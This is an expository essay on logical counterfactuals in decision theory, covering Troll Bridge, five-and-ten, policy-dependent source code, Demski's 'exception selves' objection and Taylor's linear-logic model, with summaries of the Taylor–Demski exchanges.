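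The ratio formula for conditional probability causes problems even without a troll. Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, considers an agent that will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. The agent can leave the coin fair, which is worth $3 on average, or load it toward tails, which is worth $2. A perfectly rational agent is certain to leave the coin fair, so loading it has probability zero and its expected payoff is undefined, like that of taking the $10 in five-and-ten. Treating conditional probabilities as basic would make the payoff defined, but Pruss warns that this brings other complications.

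A comment on the post adds a one-cent bonus for being perfectly rational by nature. If the agent keeps the bonus whatever it does, loading the coin is worth $2.01. But loading the coin would show that the agent was not perfectly rational, so it would lose the bonus and loading would be worth $2.00. Taylor's agent would face the same question of whether to imagine an agent that is perfectly rational or one that is not.

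Demski needs a bigger change than Pruss does. Philosophers who reject the ratio definition of conditional probability generally still accept its results when the condition has nonzero probability. Demski's agent has to depart from those results even then, as Demski acknowledges in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021).

By 2021, Demski also thought that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise someone could sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But the agent should not calculate one from the other. The two should agree in practice and be free to differ in merely hypothetical cases. In Troll Bridge, this works as follows:

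1. The agent expects +10 if it crosses and 0 if it stays, both as counterfactuals and as conditional expectations.
2. Suppose PA proves T. The conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at +10.
3. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it still crosses. It does so because it expects to gain, and the troll leaves the bridge alone.
4. A proof of T would therefore not make T true, and Löb's theorem does not apply.
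5. Without a proof of T, the conditional expectation has no reason to fall. The two expectations agree in every case that actually arises.

If no rule forces the two expectations to agree, their agreement needs another explanation. Demski illustrates the difficulty with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are $1 and $10 instead of $1,000 and $1 million. Suppose the agent believes that taking both boxes always adds $1. It takes one box as an experiment, gets $10 and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never tests that conclusion, so it may never learn that agents who take both boxes get $1.

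Demski suggests basing expectations on bets that return the stake if the agent does not take the action in question. This would stop a trader from profiting from untested claims about what the other action would have paid. But the bets must also not respond automatically to a proof like T, and Demski had not constructed bets that meet both conditions. An agent that used them would probably still need the chicken rule, although it could also cross because the bets favored crossing.

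*Passing Troll Bridge* changes logical induction. In the standard version, once a proof of T appears, a trader can bet any amount on T without risk, and the agent comes to believe it. The modified version limits how much each trader can bet. A trader with a large enough starting budget can then keep the expected value of crossing high, so a proof of T would not stop the agent from crossing. The argument relies on a conjecture about gamblers going broke, and the post calls the solution "horribly hacky". Demski objects that following logic more closely generally improves the agent's beliefs, so there should be a principled reason to follow it less closely here.

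One commenter proposed a harsher troll, which blows up the bridge if the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. No program can cross safely under this rule. For any program, if PA proves "if this program crosses, it gets −10", the troll's rule makes that sentence true, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. Taylor's agent would get −10 for crossing with any substitute program, so it would be right to stay. Demski replied that this troll punishes anyone whose expectations depart from what logic implies. An agent that follows the proofs also stays, and under this rule it has no better choice.

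Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent has no reason to modify itself. They assume that the agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, because they consider it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks. This assumption rules out trolls that read the agent's reasons. When the assumption holds, all programs that implement the same policy earn the same payoff, so Taylor's agent does not have to choose among them.

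## What else must differ if the program differs

Even when a payoff depends only on what the agent does, supposing that the agent runs a different program raises the question of how that program came to be written. Demski raised this in the comments on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, the post in which Taylor introduced the proposal. If programmers wrote A and the robot imagines running B, the imagined world no longer contradicts logic, but it seems to contradict its own history, since the programmers in it wrote A. Demski doubted that anyone could remove every such contradiction and asked why Taylor's approach was much better than keeping A fixed and imagining that it ran differently.

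Taylor answered that the history changes too. A robot that finds itself running B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B. For that to happen, something earlier must have been different, and something else before that. Taylor accepted that the supposition "has implications backwards in physical time", and when another commenter asked whether the change went all the way back, Taylor said yes. Taylor named four possible starting points for the change: the world's initial conditions, its laws of physics, a random event, or "indexical facts", which are facts about which part of the world one is.

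These possibilities change the world by very different amounts. If a factory has built one robot that runs A and another that runs B, the first can suppose that it runs B by supposing that it is the second, without supposing any change to the universe. If the program differs because of a random event, such as a slip of a programmer's finger, everything before that event stays the same. Different initial conditions or laws of physics could change almost anything.

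### A different past or different laws

Philosophers have a version of this problem that does not involve source code. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* sets out the standard view that, if the laws of nature are deterministic, any difference in the present would require either a violation of those laws or a different distant past. Neither option is as bad as a logical counterfactual, because a universe could have had other laws or another beginning without contradiction, whereas A returns X in every possible universe.

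Still, the standard view causes trouble for causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses the option that would have the best outcome if taken. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) discuss how, if acting otherwise would have meant different laws, the theory favors denying Newtonian physics, however confident one is that it is true. To see how, suppose you win $1 for correctly answering whether a certain set of deterministic laws is true.

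- If the laws are true and you are going to say yes, then yes wins the dollar. But saying no would have required different laws, so no would have been correct and would have won the dollar too.
- If the laws are true and you are going to say no, then no wins nothing. Saying yes would have required different laws, so yes would have been wrong and would also have won nothing.
- If the laws are false, no wins the dollar and yes does not.

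Saying no is never worse and sometimes better, so causal decision theory favors it even if you are 99.9% sure of the laws. Williamson and Sandgren blame the standard way of assessing counterfactuals, not the theory itself. In an earlier paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson argued that an agent can still use counterfactuals to deliberate under determinism if it separates the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is the main reason people hold causal decision theory.

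Taylor used a similar example against causal decision theory in the comments on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, another writer's response to Taylor's later work. In the example, a demon looks for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. In a universe where physics always holds, the demon never does anything, so it should not affect anyone's choices. But if an agent imagines acting differently by imagining a small violation of physics, it must also imagine the demon noticing and destroying the universe. Any action the agent is not going to take then looks disastrous.

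Policy-dependent source code can avoid the demon by keeping the laws of physics fixed and changing the past. A world in which the robot has always run B can obey those laws throughout. But a different past may also change the value of the agent's actions, and Demski's main objection concerns this.

### Repeated five-and-ten

Suppose the agent repeatedly faces five-and-ten as a choice between two paths. The left path always gives a reward of 10, and the right path 5. After many rounds, all the agent's experience favors going left. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine a program that goes right despite the same experience.

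Demski argued that the most probable world containing such a program might be very different from the real one. Perhaps programs that fail at repeated five-and-ten mostly exist in worlds where hardly anyone faces that problem. In such a world, going right might well pay 100 instead of 5. The agent would then go right in the real world, where it gets 5.

Some made-up numbers show how little this takes. Suppose that going right pays 100 in 10% of the worlds where the agent's program goes right, and 5 in the rest. Going right then looks worth

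0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5,

which beats the 10 for going left. With these payoffs, going right looks better whenever more than about 5.3% of the worlds are rich.

This could not happen in the two-program version of five-and-ten because both programs faced the same two bills. Here, the agent's world model lets the payoffs vary with the program. The model may even be accurate, since programs that go right may tend to be in richer worlds, but going right does not move the agent to one of them.

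Taylor agreed that this was a problem but asked whether logical counterfactuals did any better. It is also strange to suppose that a known optimizer, a program that always picks the best option, goes right when left is obviously best. If the agent did go right, Taylor thought it more reasonable to conclude that it was not a pure optimizer. So an agent that intends to go right on the hundredth round should expect its code to show that it is not a pure optimizer.

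### The exception selves

Demski thought Taylor had missed the point. Worlds in which the agent is not a pure optimizer may be better or worse than the real one, but this seems to have little to do with which path the agent should take. Demski described a series of "exception selves". The Nth exception self has a rule in its code that makes it go right if at least N rounds have passed and it has gone right in at most 1/N of them.

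Suppose the worlds that produce these programs are a bit wild, and about 10% of them are far better than anything the agent can achieve in the real world. By around N = 10, there should be an exception self that lives in one of these very good worlds. For N = 10, the agent's behavior could go like this:

1. The agent goes left for ten rounds. It has never gone right, so the exception self's rule now applies.
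2. The lucky exception self would go right. If the agent goes left, it cannot be that self, so going right looks better.
3. The agent goes right in rounds 11 and 12. It has now gone right in 2 rounds out of 12, or about 17%, so the rule no longer applies and it returns to the left path.
4. After round 20, it has gone right in 2 rounds out of 20, which is exactly 10%. The rule applies again, and the agent goes right in round 21.
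5. From then on, it goes right once every ten rounds.

The agent therefore never settles into going left more than 90% of the time. If it goes right in a tenth of the rounds, it earns an average of 9.5 a round (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) instead of 10. The loss here is small, but the agent keeps making the same mistake in a problem it should easily learn to solve. As Demski put it, the agent copies the lucky self because "anything else would prove the real agent unlucky".

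Taylor's agent may keep going right even after several payments of 5, because it is updateless about observations and compares whole policies by what they would earn across all the worlds it considers possible. An agent that updated on its payments would probably stop. Taylor's agent could consider the more sensible policy of going right only where that has paid well. But a different program from the exception self's would implement that policy, and the agent may have no reason to think that this program runs in a rich world. To count on being in the exception self's rich world, the agent has to copy the exception self's whole policy, including the rounds in which it goes right for 5.

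Demski admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason. Taylor had not given a decision procedure, so neither of them could calculate what the agent would do. The objection describes a way the proposal could fail, which any finished version would have to rule out.

### Utility functions that depend on the policy

Taylor replied by examining what it means not to be a pure optimizer. In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Taylor argued that a utility function is, in this sense, a rationalization of a policy. If an agent decides on a policy that does not maximize a function U, then U was not its real utility function.

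An agent that is still deciding has no settled policy to read its utility function from. It works with a preliminary idea of what it wants, and that idea may be wrong. Suppose its idea is a function U that is higher the more it goes left, and it considers going right on the tenth round. Taylor saw three ways to make sense of this:

- Going right maximizes U after all.
- The agent is maximizing some other utility function.
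- The agent is not a maximizer.

Someone who uses logical counterfactuals has to choose the first kind of world, because these counterfactuals hold the program fixed and the program maximizes U. Taylor considered this the weirdest of the three. It is hard to imagine how going right could maximize U, but easy to imagine an agent that wants something else. Taylor conceded that the other two might also be weird in a way that causes problems, but thought they could hardly be as weird as the first.

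Demski's complaint was that the strangeness of the imagined worlds changes the payoffs. This answer is good only if the complaint is about the strangeness itself. Imagining the same program going right in an otherwise unchanged world involves a contradiction, but the right path is still worth 5 there, so the agent goes left. Nobody has a theory that makes such reasoning reliable, but in this problem the incoherent supposition leads to the better action, while the coherent one may not.

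Taylor also wrote that the problem could arise because agents with complicated utility functions probably come from different processes than agents with simple ones. Each odd exception an agent makes gives it more evidence that an unusual process produced it. Taylor compared this to the smoking lesion problem and expected the proposal to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since in both, the kind of agent one is follows from one's policy. Taylor suggested reanalyzing the smoking lesion or a similar problem, but was unsure of having the right concepts to do so.

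The severity of the problem depends on where the imagined change begins. If a programmer's finger slipped yesterday, the payoffs are still 10 and 5, and the agent goes left. But the agent needs a reason to imagine a slip rather than some other history, which might be a more probable source of a program that goes right. Darmani's smallest edit would also keep the payoffs the same, but only by cutting the link between what the programmers wrote and what the robot runs. In the imagined world, the programmers still wrote A but the robot runs a different program, and Taylor had hoped to avoid this clash by changing the past.

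By the end of the exchange, Demski found the proposal more plausible than at first but still expected it to fail because of the problem of the exception selves.

### Five-and-ten in linear logic

After an attempt to model five-and-ten in linear logic, Taylor moved back toward counterfactual nonrealism, the view that the April proposal had replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains that this logic treats formulas as resources. Using a premise generally uses it up, whereas classical logic lets us use it as often as we like.

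Taylor's example is a vending machine. The formula "$1 → CandyBar" means that we can exchange a dollar for a candy bar, and "$1 → Gumball" means the same for a gumball. Someone with a single dollar can make either exchange but not both. Real-world choices are often like this. For example, an agent that takes one bill gives up the chance to take the other.

The model of five-and-ten has two rules for acting:

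TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive

TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen

The symbol ⊗ means having both things at once. With TakeFive, the agent gives up being at the start and gets being at the end, $5, and a token that records its action. The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to End with as much money as possible. The proof is also a plan, which the agent carries out by applying the rules in order. The best plan is to use TakeTen.

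Two more rules connect the agent to its program, M:

MachineFive: ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")

MachineTen: ITookTen → Ret(M, "Ten")

Ret(M, "Five") is the statement that M returns "Five". The agent believes that its source code is M in the sense that M always returns the action the agent takes, so after taking a bill, the agent can conclude what M returns. If another machine runs the same program, the agent also learns what that machine does. The tokens and the statements about M are ordinary classical facts, so the agent can use them repeatedly.

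The agent cannot use the Machine rules to predict its own choice, because each rule needs a token that the agent gets only by acting. It could try to run M in advance, but M takes longer to finish the longer the agent deliberates. Taylor notes that the model would fail if M had to answer within a fixed number of steps. The agent could then run M to the end, find out what it was going to do, and do the opposite.

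In a sense, counterfactuals do not exist in this model. Both actions use up Start and there is only one Start, so there cannot be both a fact about what happens if the agent takes the $5 and a fact about what happens if it takes the $10. The agent can still construct either a proof that uses TakeFive or one that uses TakeTen. Taylor interprets this to mean that the alternatives exist in the agent's map of the world, which permits more than can happen, but not in the world itself.

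Taylor also checked the model for spurious counterfactuals. If the agent becomes sure that M returns "Five", it can plan to take the $10 and use MachineTen to conclude that M returns "Ten". From this contradiction it can prove that it gets any amount, such as $1,000,000. An agent that looks for the highest guaranteed payoff would follow this plan and take the $10, so it can never be correctly sure that it will take the $5.

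This is essentially Benson-Tilsen's earlier solution for proof-based agents, and it has a similar effect to the chicken rule. In the April exchange, Taylor had agreed with Demski that counterfactual nonrealism probably needs something like that rule and that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that use it. Taylor did not apply the linear-logic model to Troll Bridge, so moving back to nonrealism left that problem open.

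### Why Taylor moved back

Taylor gave two reasons for the change. One was a growing worry that policy-dependent source code requires an ensemble of deterministic universes, not just one. A single deterministic universe has one history, in which the robot runs A. A fact about what would have happened if it had run B requires other universes, with different beginnings or different laws. The agent also needs to know which universes go with which policies and how much weight to give each universe. Its choice can depend on those weights, as the exception selves show.

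The other reason was that Taylor had become less worried about nonrealism's own problems, such as the difficulty of judging another agent's action from outside. The linear-logic model may help because an observer who knows that M returned "Five" can still see that TakeTen was among the rules and led to $10, whereas material conditionals about the $10 would be vacuous. Taylor was still not confident, but considered the model a more precise account of how counterfactuals do and do not exist.

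Demski did not see what linear logic contributed, since the model avoids spurious counterfactuals by a known method and Taylor seemed to use the logic only to describe a world model. Demski had heard a more radical suggestion, that an agent be allowed to use a fact about its own action only once, so that it could not construct the troublesome proofs. But that restriction could do harm in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's output matters twice, in the predictor's forecast and in the agent's own choice. Taylor's model avoids this because it treats the program's output as a classical fact.

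Taylor replied that five-and-ten is hard even without spurious counterfactuals, since causal and evidential decision theory both have known problems with it. The linear-logic agent also has advantages over modal UDT, a form of proof-based UDT. It needs no infinite search for proofs, handles multi-step problems more neatly, and can work without knowing its source code, although it then cannot account for other machines running the same program. Taylor also found the model better motivated, because each of its rules describes something the agent can do or learn, while modal UDT searches for material conditionals without a clear reason why they should guide a choice.

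*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* makes the broader criticism that avoiding spurious counterfactuals is weak evidence that a system represents counterfactuals well. Spurious counterfactuals arise when someone uses the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, so almost any other system will avoid them. A philosophical argument for the system would be more persuasive. Taylor answered that the model was mainly meant to show that an agent can have choices, in some sense, while believing that they match the output of a particular program, rather than to deal with spurious counterfactuals.

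When someone later asked which posts to read for Taylor's current thinking about decision theory, Taylor still endorsed the linear-logic model. Taylor also listed the post on policy-dependent source code, but noted that the idea "works less well than I thought it did at the time of writing".
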